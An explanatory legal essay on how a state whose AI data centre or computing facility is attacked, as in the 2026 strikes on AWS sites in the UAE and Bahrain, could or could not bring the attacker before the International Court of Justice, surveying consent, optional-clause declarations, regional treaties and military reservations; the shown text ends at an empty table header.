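# How a strike on an AI facility could reach an international court

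## Why a struck state needs the attacker's consent to go to court

An international court can hear one state's claim against another only if the state being sued has accepted the court's jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide the case. Whether a court has jurisdiction is a separate question from which state is right. In most countries, by contrast, the owner of a bombed building can sue the bomber without the bomber's consent. The need for consent between states became a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when armed forces began hitting data centres, the buildings of networked computers where companies train and run AI models.

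### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, gives this sequence and adds that people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. According to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

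Some of the damage has proved permanent. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Nobody can attribute the Bahrain losses to the drone of 1 March alone, because Bahrain was hit again before September. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported another outage on 24 March, and at the start of April Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which houses AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026).

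Accounts of that first day conflict. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places the strikes in the UAE before sunrise. Amazon's status log, quoted by 404 Media, records objects hitting one of the sites at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Someone may have mistaken Pacific time for Gulf time. The Intercept dates the attack three days into the war, which is too late to match the log.

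The disagreement over Bahrain matters more. In a post reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS said that a drone had struck "in close proximity" to the site. RUSI attributes the damage to debris. Just Security could not tell whether Iran had narrowly missed the data centre or had been aiming at something else, while *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts all three sites as targets. On this evidence, the UAE could show a deliberate attack on a data centre much more easily than Bahrain could, at least for 1 March.

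Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards, which carried out the strikes, wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Intercept gives the purpose as highlighting that role, which makes more sense because a drone strike is a poor way to find out what a server does. Neither Just Security nor UNIDIR found public evidence that any military was using these buildings.

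Data centres in Tehran came under attack too. Early on 11 March a missile destroyed a building of the state-run Bank Sepah. Accounts of the building differ. *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026), from the London-based opposition broadcaster Iran International, says the bank was processing military salaries there at the time. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data centre, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke of a bank branch full of employees, according to RTHK (2026). It is also unclear which state fired. Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel together, and NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* attributes a March strike on a Tehran data centre to "US or Israeli forces". This uncertainty would complicate a court case, because a claimant has to name its defendant and show what that defendant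 did.

The strike that came closest to an AI laboratory followed on 6 April, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president, Massoud Tajrishi, wrote in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026) that a direct US-Israeli airstrike had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its computing centre. According to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*, he told reporters that the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian and served hundreds of companies, and that the attackers "did not want us to achieve AI technology". Al Jazeera found no official American or Israeli reason for the attacks on universities. However, The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel announced it would attack alleged military infrastructure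 at academic sites. Tajrishi's account of the motive is still the victim's inference.

All of this happened during a war, but an AI facility could also be attacked in peacetime. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states should deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The measures they describe escalate from espionage and covert sabotage of training runs to cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. They offer this partly as a forecast of what rivals would do anyway. If they are right, some future claimant will be a state at peace that has lost a data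 centre and strongly suspects who destroyed it.

### Why the ban on force does not open a court

In this example, the UAE is the struck state, where the facility stood, and Iran is the attacking state. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory. Both countries are UN members, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear the UAE's claim only if Iran has consented to its jurisdiction.

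A struck state can bring its attacker before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) only if the attacker has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Every UN member is automatically a party to the ICJ's Statute, the treaty that sets out the Court's powers, but that only entitles a state to appear there. Article 36 of the Statute limits the Court to cases that the parties refer to it, matters specially provided for in the UN Charter or a treaty in force, and disputes over which states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance. The Charter makes no such special provision. Pakistan argued that it did after India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft in 1999, citing Article 2(4) and several other Charter articles, but the Court ruled in 2000 that none of them conferred compulsory jurisdiction. The UN Security Council may recommend that two states take a dispute to the Court, but either state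 can decline.

The International Court of Justice needs the accused state's consent however grave the alleged wrong. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda there on 28 May 2002, alleging armed aggression and massive violations of human rights on its territory. The allegations included genocide against 3.5 million Congolese. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2006), the judges found by fifteen votes to two that they had no jurisdiction.

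The DRC and Rwanda had both joined the Genocide Convention. Its Article IX is a compromissory clause, which sends disputes about a treaty to a named court or tribunal. But Rwanda had joined with a reservation, a condition that excludes some disputes from what a state accepts. In it, Rwanda declared that it did not consider itself bound by Article IX. The DRC made two arguments in reply.

Congo first argued that Rwanda had withdrawn the reservation. The argument had some basis, because in 1995 Rwanda's president had adopted a decree withdrawing every reservation the country had made to a treaty, and the official journal had published it. The Court held that a domestic decree has no effect between states until the other parties receive notice, and it had no evidence that Rwanda had notified the UN Secretary-General. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister had also promised that past reservations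 would "shortly be withdrawn". The judges accepted that a justice minister might sometimes bind her state, but found this promise too vague to do so.

Second, the DRC replied that the reservation was void because the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may contract out of. The Court agreed that the ban is a peremptory norm but did not accept that this made the reservation void. A court needs consent before it may judge a breach, even if the duty is owed to every state or no treaty can set it aside. No peremptory norm obliges a state to accept the Court's jurisdiction in disputes about genocide. Rwanda was still bound by the ban, since its reservation only excluded the Court's jurisdiction.

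Judge Koroma dissented. He pointed out that Article IX is the only article of the Genocide Convention that specifically mentions a state's responsibility for genocide, and argued that a state that opts out of it defeats the treaty's purpose. This is a serious argument, but it would do little for the owner of a bombed server hall, because it depends on the purpose of the Genocide Convention, and no treaty has the purpose of holding states responsible for attacks on AI facilities. According to one of the opinions published with the International Court of Justice's judgment, the DRC had urged the judges to act "boldly and creatively", and they were right to decline.

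The DRC had other arguments as well, and they failed for duller reasons. The Court's own summary, the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), counts eleven bases of jurisdiction in all:

| What the DRC relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Genocide Convention; convention on racial discrimination | Rwanda had reservations against both clauses |
| Convention against Torture | Rwanda had never joined |
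| Convention on discrimination against women; Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aviation | The DRC had not first proposed arbitration, as both clauses require |
| Constitutions of the World Health Organization and UNESCO | The DRC showed no dispute of the kind those clauses cover |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | It entered into force between the two states after the treaties at issue |
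| Convention on privileges and immunities of UN agencies | The DRC did not pursue it |
| Rwanda's participation in the case | Rwanda had appeared only to object |
| An earlier order keeping the case on the Court's list | The order had left jurisdiction open |

A government whose data centre was destroyed would face the same checks: whether the attacker joined the treaty, what reservations the attacker made, whether the dispute is really about that treaty, and whether the government bringing the case has taken every preliminary step.

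The judgment did not clear Rwanda. The Court stressed that states must obey the Charter and the rest of international law, and remain responsible for their breaches, whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. An attacking state that keeps out of court may still have acted unlawfully, even though no judge has ruled on its conduct.

### Who can sue whom, and how states consent

Only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ. The UAE could try to sue Iran there, but Amazon could not. Neither of them could use the court to sue the officer who ordered the launch.

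A company can instead seek arbitration under an investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. If the company's home state has such a treaty with the state where the facility stands (the host state), the company can claim that the host failed to protect the site. This doesn't require Iran's consent, because the claim is against the host state. Criminal courts try only individuals, according to the handbook of the International Court of Justice, and a prosecutor brings the case. The International Criminal Court can try some people whose own state never joined it, if the crime took place on a member's territory. Neither route is a case against the attacking state itself, which would still require that state's consent.

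States consent in these ways:

- A declaration under the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute, accepts the Court in advance for legal disputes in general.
- A compromissory clause covers disputes about the treaty that contains it.
- A special agreement sends one existing dispute to a court.
- A state can also accept the Court after a claimant has filed, in words or by unmistakable conduct.
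- Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accept arbitration or a court for many maritime disputes.
- An investment treaty usually contains a standing offer to arbitrate with the other state's investors.
- A state that joins a human rights court accepts claims against itself, and one that joins the International Criminal Court accepts prosecutions of individuals.

The ICJ also gives advisory opinions to UN bodies, but these bind no state.

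Consent of the first kind can be short. Iceland's declaration of February 2026, reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, accepts the Court's jurisdiction until Iceland gives notice of withdrawal. Its reservation subjects disputes about the law of the sea to the limits that already apply under the UN convention. The declaration also applies "on condition of reciprocity", so each side may rely on the other's reservations, and the Court has jurisdiction only where the two acceptances overlap. A claimant's broad declaration therefore does not widen the Court's jurisdiction over an attacker whose own declaration is narrow.

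### What changes the available routes

The first question is who owns the facility, because a foreign owner may hold treaty rights that the struck state lacks. Ownership in the Gulf is complicated. RUSI describes American companies that own, operate or rent facilities there, or run them with local partners. At Batelco's headquarters, the building belonged to a Bahraini company and some of the equipment inside served Amazon, so a single missile could damage the property of two owners with different rights. Sharif's computing centre was part of an Iranian university and had no foreign investor, so only Iran could bring the claim.

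The facility's location determines which state is the claimant, and therefore which treaties it shares with the attacker. If the target were in Tehran instead of Dubai, Iran would be the claimant rather than the respondent, its opponent would be the United States or Israel, and different treaties would be relevant. A strike on a facility at sea could also bring in the law of the sea, which would not apply to a strike on a suburban warehouse.

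The manner of an attack also affects whether a struck state can bring a case. The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyberattack disrupted services at Bank Sepah and another state-run bank the day before the missile hit Bank Sepah. If the cyberattack had been the only attack, Iran would have needed to prove who did it before consent could help. The Revolutionary Guards took credit for the Gulf strikes, which gives the UAE a named defendant. But it also gives Iran a reason to call the whole affair a military operation, and some states have worded their consent to exclude disputes over military operations.

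## Which states have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in general

A struck state would be in the best position if its attacker had made a declaration under the optional clause. Such a declaration can cover any breach of international law, including an unlawful use of force, so the struck state would not have to base its claim on a treaty about aviation or trade. But both states must have made a declaration, and most of the likely attackers have not.

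### How two declarations create jurisdiction

To take a far-fetched example, if Dutch agents wrecked a data centre near Dublin, Ireland could take the Netherlands to the Court because both states have accepted its jurisdiction in broad terms.

A state accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general by depositing a declaration with the UN Secretary-General. Ireland did so in 2011, and the Netherlands deposited its current declaration in 2017. The acceptance dates from the deposit rather than the signature. Iceland's foreign minister signed a declaration on 9 February 2026, but the United Nations' *Iceland* (2026) dates the acceptance to 26 February, when Iceland deposited it.

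According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), each accepting state may in principle sue any other that has accepted the same obligation, and undertakes to appear if another sues it. Where the Irish and Dutch declarations match, Ireland needs no further agreement from the Dutch government to sue.

Ireland then files an application, and the judges ask whether both declarations covered the dispute on the day of filing. The Dutch declaration excludes only disputes over events more than a hundred years old, and the Irish one excludes only disputes with the United Kingdom about Northern Ireland, so both cover a sabotage claim. If the Dutch government disagreed, the judges would decide, because the Statute lets them determine the extent of their own jurisdiction.

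Once Ireland has filed, the Netherlands cannot end the case by withdrawing its declaration. The Court established this in 1953, in a case that Liechtenstein had brought against Guatemala a few weeks before Guatemala's declaration expired. Kenya withdrew its declaration on 24 September 2021, while the Court was deciding its sea border with Somalia, and the Court still ruled less than three weeks later.

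A state may be able to avoid a case by withdrawing its acceptance before the claimant files. Colombia ended its acceptance on 5 December 2001, and Nicaragua sued it the next day. Nicaragua argued that Colombia had to give reasonable notice before withdrawing, but the court did not decide this because it found that Colombia had consented to its jurisdiction in a treaty. Many declarations allow withdrawal with immediate effect, so a government planning to destroy a rival's data centre has a reason to withdraw first.

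A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction just before it sues. Portugal deposited its declaration in December 1955 and sued India three days later over access to Portuguese enclaves inside Indian territory. India objected to the timing and lost on this point. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, quotes the Court's answer that a state that has accepted jurisdiction must expect a newcomer to sue it on the day the newcomer joins. So a struck state that has never accepted jurisdiction could deposit a declaration after the strike, word it to cover past events, and file at once. This works only if the attacker accepted jurisdiction earlier and did not exclude suits by newcomers, and many states do exclude them.

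### Who has accepted

With Iceland's declaration, 75 states have accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). That is about 39 per cent of the United Nations' 193 members.

That figure overstates how many states a claimant could sue over a strike. Penny found that 58 of the 74 declarations before Iceland's contained at least one substantive reservation. Three of the 74 are each limited to a single subject and could not cover a missile attack on a data centre. Egypt's, from 1957, applies only to certain disputes about the Suez Canal. Equatorial Guinea's, from 2017, applies to disputes about the immunity of states, their senior officials and their property. Iran's is also about immunity.

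Most of the dates below come from the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, which reproduces the declarations. Iceland's declaration is the latest change listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*.

| State | Current status | Date and history |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Has not accepted | Accepted in 1946; gave notice of termination on 7 October 1985 |
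| China | Has not accepted | The Republic of China accepted in 1946; Beijing disowned that declaration in 1972 |
| Russia | Has not accepted | Neither Russia nor the Soviet Union ever made a declaration |
| France | Has not accepted | Ended its 1966 declaration on 10 January 1974 |
| United Kingdom | Accepts, but demands six months' notice of any claim | Current declaration from 22 February 2017 |
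| Israel | Has not accepted | First accepted in 1950; withdrew in November 1985 |
| Iran | Accepts only for disputes about state immunity | Current declaration from 26 June 2023; ended an earlier one in 1951 |
| India | Accepts, but excludes armed conflict | Current declaration from 27 September 2019; replaced one from 1974 |
| Pakistan | Accepts, but excludes armed conflict | Current declaration from 29 March 2017; replaced one from 1960 |
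| Japan | Accepts broadly | Accepted in 1958; current declaration from 6 October 2015 |
| South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain | Have not accepted | None has ever made a declaration |
| Taiwan | Cannot accept under the optional clause | Not a party to the Statute |
| Germany | Accepts, but excludes military deployments abroad and military use of its territory | Current declaration from 2008 |
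| Netherlands | Accepts broadly | Current declaration from 2017; replaced one from 1956 |
| Ireland | Accepts broadly | Current declaration from 2011 |
| Canada | Accepts, but demands six months' notice of any claim | Current declaration from 28 August 2023; replaced one from 1994 |
| Australia | Accepts broadly, except on maritime boundaries | Current declaration from March 2002; replaced one from 1975 |
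| Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | Accept broadly | All four made declarations between 1956 and 1958; Norway has since revised its own |
| Iceland | Accepts broadly, with limits on law-of-the-sea disputes | Current declaration from 26 February 2026 |

Large data centre hosts such as Ireland, Japan and the Netherlands have made declarations broadly accepting the Court's jurisdiction, but they can use these only against states that have also accepted it. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not. If Russian agents burned down a data centre in Ireland, Ireland could not use its declaration to sue Russia. In practice, the declaration lets other accepting states sue Ireland.

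The UAE and Bahrain, which Iran hit in 2026, have never made a declaration accepting the Court's general jurisdiction. Either government could make one by letter to the UN Secretary-General, but that would not be enough to bring a case over the strikes, because Iran's own declaration covers only disputes about immunity.

Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the Court's general jurisdiction. In *United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*, its legal adviser, Langrish, cited this acceptance to the General Assembly as proof of support for the Court. Penny doubts that the declaration has any meaningful compulsory effect, because a claimant must give Britain six months' notice, during which Britain can change its terms with immediate effect. I would not count Britain among the states that a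 victim could reliably sue this way.

### Why the United States, France and Israel left

The American withdrawal resulted from the case that most resembles an attack on an AI facility. On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours, attacking ports and oil installations, and backing the Contra rebels. Three days earlier, anticipating the case, the United States had notified the UN that, with immediate effect, its declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states.

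This failed because the United States had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the Court held in November 1984 that the promise also applied to the last-minute change. The United States also challenged Nicaragua's acceptance. Nicaragua had unconditionally accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor, and the Statute carries such acceptances over to the present Court. But Nicaragua seems never to have completed its ratification. The United Nations still records only a 1939 telegram saying that the document would follow. The Court treated the declaration as valid anyway, partly because everyone had done so for many years.

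The United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case in January 1985 and gave notice in October that it was ending its declaration. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, told the Senate that the arrangement was lopsided because others could sue the United States, while the Soviet Union and its allies had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The case continued without the United States, and the Court ruled against it in June 1986. The withdrawal came too late to stop Nicaragua's claim, but it has blocked every later claim against the United States that relied on the optional clause, and would block any that Iran might bring over Sharif University.

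France also withdrew its acceptance in the middle of a case. Australia and New Zealand sued it in May 1973 over nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. France refused to appear, arguing that the Court plainly lacked jurisdiction because the French declaration excluded matters of national defence. In June the judges issued an interim order against further tests that would drop fallout on the two countries. France carried on testing, and the UN received its notice of termination on 10 January 1974. The Court never decided whether the defence exclusion applied. It closed the case that December because it found that France had publicly promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, which left nothing to decide.

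Israel's exit is harder to explain. Its notice, which reached the UN on 21 November 1985, is one sentence long and gives no reason. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's ambassador to the UN, signed it. No state was suing Israel at the Court at the time. The notice arrived about six weeks after the American one, which suggests that Israel was following its ally. The timing is the only evidence for this in the UN's record.

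### What Iran accepted in 2023

Iran ended its earlier declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in July 1951, weeks into a case that Britain had brought against it over the nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. It did not make another for more than seventy years.

Iran filed its new declaration on 26 June 2023. The next day it sued Canada over a law that allows victims of terrorism to sue Iran and collect from Iranian state property. Penny reports that two commentators thought the declaration looked designed for the case. He still expects the Court to find that it has jurisdiction, because it allowed Portugal to sue India soon after Portugal filed its own declaration. Canada responded two months later by narrowing its declaration.

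Iran's declaration accepts the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about "the jurisdictional immunities of the State and State property" and about immunity from "measures of constraint". The first protects a state from trial in another country's courts, and the second protects its property from seizure. The declaration provides that "no other dispute shall be entertained by the Court".

I think the UAE would fail if it tried to bring a drone strike under this. If a Gulf government owned the data centre, its lawyers might call the strike a "measure of constraint" against state property, but in the law of immunity that phrase refers to steps such as freezing a bank account or seizing a building in connection with a court case. The Revolutionary Guards were not enforcing a judgment, and Amazon's buildings were not state property.

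Because of reciprocity, the narrow wording of Iran's declaration also limits the claims Iran can bring under it. Even if the United States had a broad declaration today, Iran could use its own to sue only over immunity.

### Why Taiwan cannot appear

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it is an obvious target in any conflict over AI. But it could not bring an optional-clause case over an attack on its factories or data centres.

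The Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, made a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in October 1946. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, which told the Secretary-General in December 1972 that it did not recognise the 1946 declaration. China remained a party to the Court's Statute without having accepted its jurisdiction in general, and Taiwan was not a party to the Statute.

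A state outside the UN can join the Court's Statute, as Switzerland did in 1948, more than 50 years before it joined the UN. But the General Assembly sets the conditions for joining based on a recommendation from the Security Council, and China could veto that recommendation.

Security Council Resolution 9 of 1946 also opens the Court to states outside the Statute that deposit a special declaration. To use this route, Taiwan would first have to persuade the judges that it is a state, and most governments do not formally recognise it as one. Even then, under the resolution, Taiwan could not rely on its general acceptance against an optional-clause state without that state's explicit agreement. General acceptance would not help against China, the most likely attacker, because China has no declaration for Taiwan to rely on.

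### Two treaties that work like the optional clause

States can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes in general by treaty. Two regional treaties do this among their members, and both can apply to states that have made no declaration or only a narrow one.

The 1948 American Treaty on Pacific Settlement, known as the Pact of Bogotá, commits its members in Article XXXI to accept the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with one another for as long as the treaty is in force. The article's wording closely follows the optional clause and extends to any question of international law. Brazil, Mexico and Chile, which all host large data centres, are members. The Pact matters most for Brazil, whose own declaration under the optional clause lapsed decades ago. The United States signed the Pact but never ratified it, and Canada has not joined.

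The Pact excludes matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction and matters that a settlement, judgment or treaty had already dealt with by 1948. A claimant must also show that neither side could plausibly expect to settle the dispute by direct negotiation. These rules would not normally bar a claim over a new strike on a data centre.

Nicaragua has already used the Pact to bring a case about cross-border attacks. It sued Honduras in July 1986 for letting Contra forces operate from Honduran territory. Two months earlier, Honduras had rewritten its optional-clause declaration to exclude armed conflicts, and it argued that the same exclusion limited Article XXXI of the Pact. In 1988 the judges unanimously rejected this argument, holding that the Pact was a separate commitment that a member could narrow only through a reservation to the Pact itself. If another member's forces hit a Mexican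 data centre, Mexico might therefore be able to bring a case to the Court even if the attacker's declaration excluded military disputes.

Withdrawal from the Pact of Bogotá takes effect a year after a state gives notice. The Pact had given the Court jurisdiction over Nicaragua's 2001 case against Colombia. In November 2012 Colombia lost a large area of sea in the judgment, and eight days later it gave notice that it was leaving the Pact. Over the next year Nicaragua filed two more cases against Colombia, the second on the last day before the withdrawal took effect. In 2016 the Court held that the Pact still gave it jurisdiction in both.

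Members of the 1957 European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes agree in Article 1 to submit their international legal disputes to the ICJ. They include the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. France signed the convention but did not ratify it, and Ireland and Finland are not members.

The convention does not cover domestic matters, disputes that the two states have agreed to settle by another procedure, or disputes over events before it came into force between them. In 2005 the Court relied on the last exclusion to reject a case that Liechtenstein had brought against Germany in 2001 over property confiscated by Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Liechtenstein complained about how Germany had treated the property in the 1990s, but the Court ruled that the real source of the dispute lay in the 1940s and 1950s. This exclusion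 would not apply to a future strike on a data centre.

Members may also exclude clearly defined subjects. Article 35 lets them copy the reservations in their optional-clause declarations into the convention by a simple notice, which implies that those reservations do not carry over automatically. If British agents sabotaged a Norwegian data centre, Norway might therefore avoid the six months' warning that Britain requires under the optional clause, unless Britain had sent such a notice. The convention is unlikely to help against the states now attacking data centres, because Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it.

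## Reservations and notice conditions that keep military strikes out

A state may choose which disputes its declaration covers, and several have excluded the actions of their armed forces. In 2024 about fifteen of the 74 declarations in force had an express military exclusion, according to Julian Chorus in Völkerrechtsblog's *Yet to Be Deployed?* (2024). He found no case that the Court had explicitly turned away because of one. Claimants may have read the exclusions and decided not to sue, or found a treaty to sue under instead. The exact reach of these exclusions is therefore uncertain, and the best evidence is how the judges have read reservations on other subjects.

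### Hostilities and self-defence

India has one of the widest exclusions. Its 2019 declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, leaves out disputes connected with "hostilities, armed conflicts, individual or collective actions taken in self-defence" and with "other similar or related acts". India had used those words since 1974, and the 2019 declaration added measures for "protection of national security and ensuring national defence".

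Pakistan's declaration had no military exclusion until 2017. It now excludes "any aspect of hostilities", self-defence, the deployment of armed forces abroad and, as a separate item, "all matters related to the national security" of Pakistan. Greece's 1994 declaration excluded only "defensive military action", but its 2015 declaration extends the exclusion to "military activities and measures" that Greece takes to protect its territory, defence or national security.

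Hungary's 1992 exclusion closely follows India's 1974 wording. Romania's 2015 exclusion lists hostilities, war, armed conflict, self-defence and forces abroad, but does not mention similar acts. Nigeria's 1998 exclusion is the shortest of these and covers "hostilities or armed conflict, whether internal or international in character".

All six reservations would keep an air strike out of court. If Romanian aircraft bombed a data centre near Stockholm, Sweden could hardly argue that the dispute was unrelated to hostilities. Romania would not have to show that it had acted lawfully, either, because its reservation excludes disputes about self-defence, including whether self-defence justified the bombing.

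It is harder to tell whether these reservations cover covert sabotage. Suppose an intelligence officer corrupts the software that controls a data centre's cooling in peacetime, and the servers burn out. Nobody has fired a weapon, so the Nigerian and Romanian exclusions probably do not apply. Hungary could argue that sabotage is an act "similar or related" to hostilities. India and Pakistan could argue more simply that the operation concerned their national security. Greece could make the same argument, although it is unclear whether the word "military" in its reservation also limits the "measures".

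A government that denies the sabotage can still make these arguments. Its lawyers would say that it did nothing and that, in any case, the claim as the victim describes it concerns national security. They would have to convince the judges, because none of the six declarations lets the government decide what the exclusion covers. Mexico's declaration does let its government decide which matters are domestic, because it excludes whatever is domestic "in the opinion of the Mexican Government".

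Sudan's exclusion covers disputes over events in any period when Sudan is "engaged in hostilities as a belligerent", whatever their subject. If Sudan were at war with one neighbour and Sudanese agents wrecked a data centre in an uninvolved country, the exclusion would apply even if the sabotage had no connection with the war.

### Armed forces abroad

Germany has replaced its 2008 declaration. The foreign minister signed the new one on 21 October 2025, Germany deposited it on 29 October, and it took effect the next day. The Dutch Treaty Database still shows the old text, but the new one appears in a government paper to parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025).

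Germany kept its military exclusion word for word. It covers any dispute connected with "the deployment of armed forces abroad" or with the military use of German territory or airspace. Latvia's exclusion, in the International Court of Justice's *Latvia, Republic of* (2019), is almost identical.

Both halves of Germany's reservation cover air strikes. German pilots who bombed a foreign data centre would be armed forces abroad. If Germany launched a missile from its own soil, no soldier would leave the country, but Germany would be using its territory for a military purpose.

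Whether the exclusion covers sabotage depends on who carried it out. Germany's foreign intelligence service is a civilian agency, so an operation by its officers would probably fall outside the exclusion. An army hacker at a desk in Germany is harder to classify. The English word "deployment" suggests moving troops or weapons into position, which doesn't fit the hacker's work well. The Völkerrechtsblog article points out that the German text has "Verwendung", which means "use" and could cover operations without physical force. Chorus treated the English and German versions of the 2008 declaration as equally authentic. The argument from the German wording is weaker for the new declaration, because the Deutscher Bundestag paper labels the English text the original and the German a translation. Germany might do better to argue that the hacker's work at the desk was itself a military use of German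 territory.

Lithuania's exclusion is much narrower. It covers only military operations that an international security or defence organisation has approved by consensus or unanimity, so it would cover a strike that NATO had agreed on but not one that Lithuania decided on alone.

### How the Court reads an exclusion

The most useful precedent is a fisheries dispute between Spain and Canada. On 10 May 1994 Canada changed its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over its conservation measures against fishing vessels in part of the north-west Atlantic. Two days later it amended its law so that officials could police fishing beyond its 200-mile zone. In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port, and Spain sued.

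In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1998), Spain argued that the case was about Canada's lack of any right to act against Spanish ships on the high seas. The Court instead treated it as a dispute over Canada's fishing measures and their enforcement, applied Canada's exclusion of such disputes and dismissed the case. In passages that Penny quotes, the judges read a reservation "in a natural and reasonable way", with regard to the state's intention, and saw no reason to read it restrictively. They accepted that a state may make a reservation because it feels "vulnerable about the legality" of its own policy.

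This reasoning would help a government that plans an unlawful strike. The government could change its declaration to exclude disputes over operations against foreign computing facilities, then attack two days later. The Court would probably apply the exclusion unless the government had promised to give notice before changing its declaration. The struck state also could not easily avoid a hostilities exclusion by calling a bombing a property dispute, since the judges decide for themselves what a dispute is about.

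### Commonwealth members, multilateral treaties and newcomers

Some exclusions depend on who is suing rather than on what happened. India's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with any state that "is or has been a Member of the Commonwealth of Nations". This exclusion defeated Pakistan's case over the naval aircraft India shot down in August 1999. Pakistan argued that the Court's Statute did not permit such a condition, but in *Aerial Incident* (2000) the judges held that the Statute's list of conditions was not exhaustive. They considered themselves "bound to apply" the exclusion whatever India's reasons for it. They did not need to rule on India's exclusion of hostilities, which remains untested.

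Canada excludes disputes with any country that "is" a Commonwealth member, while Britain excludes any that "is or has been" one. Ireland left the Commonwealth in 1949, so it could not use its declaration to sue Britain over a wrecked data centre in Dublin, but Canada's wording would not stop it from suing Canada. Penny counts 55 UN members that Canada's exclusion shuts out, whether Canada used a missile or a virus.

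India also excludes disputes about a multilateral treaty unless every party to the treaty takes part in the case. The UN Charter has 193 parties, so this condition will never be met in a case about Article 2(4). But customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law, also bans the use of force, so a struck state can rely on that instead.

The Court accepted this approach in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The American declaration of 1946 excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless all treaty parties "affected by the decision" joined the case. The United States argued that Honduras, Costa Rica and El Salvador would be affected, and that Nicaragua's customary claims merely repeated its treaty claims. The International Court of Justice (1984) replied that rules such as the ban on force remain binding as custom even after states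 have written them into a treaty. It put off deciding which states were affected until the judges could see the outlines of their final ruling. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the judges held by eleven votes to four that they had to apply the reservation, and they decided Nicaragua's claims about the use of force under custom.

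Pakistan may have tried to close this gap in its 2017 text, which also excludes disputes under "any other international obligation" that Pakistan "has specifically undertaken", on similar conditions. But customary law binds Pakistan without any specific undertaking, so a claim under the customary ban on force probably falls outside this exclusion too.

Many states also have a clause that typically excludes cases in which the claimant accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for the dispute in question, or less than twelve months before filing. Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and Pakistan all have such a clause. To avoid Britain's, the Marshall Islands waited a full year after depositing its declaration on 24 April 2013 and sued Britain on 24 April 2014.

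Iceland accepted the Court's jurisdiction in February 2026. If someone destroyed an Icelandic data centre this month, Iceland could sue the Netherlands at once but could not sue Japan until late February 2027. In the meantime, Japan could change its own declaration with immediate effect. A government that already has a narrow declaration might try to widen it after a strike. Portugal's twelve-month clause covers this case, because it also applies to amendments that bring a dispute within a declaration's scope.

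| Exclusion | Examples | Air or missile strike | Sabotage by civilian agents in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
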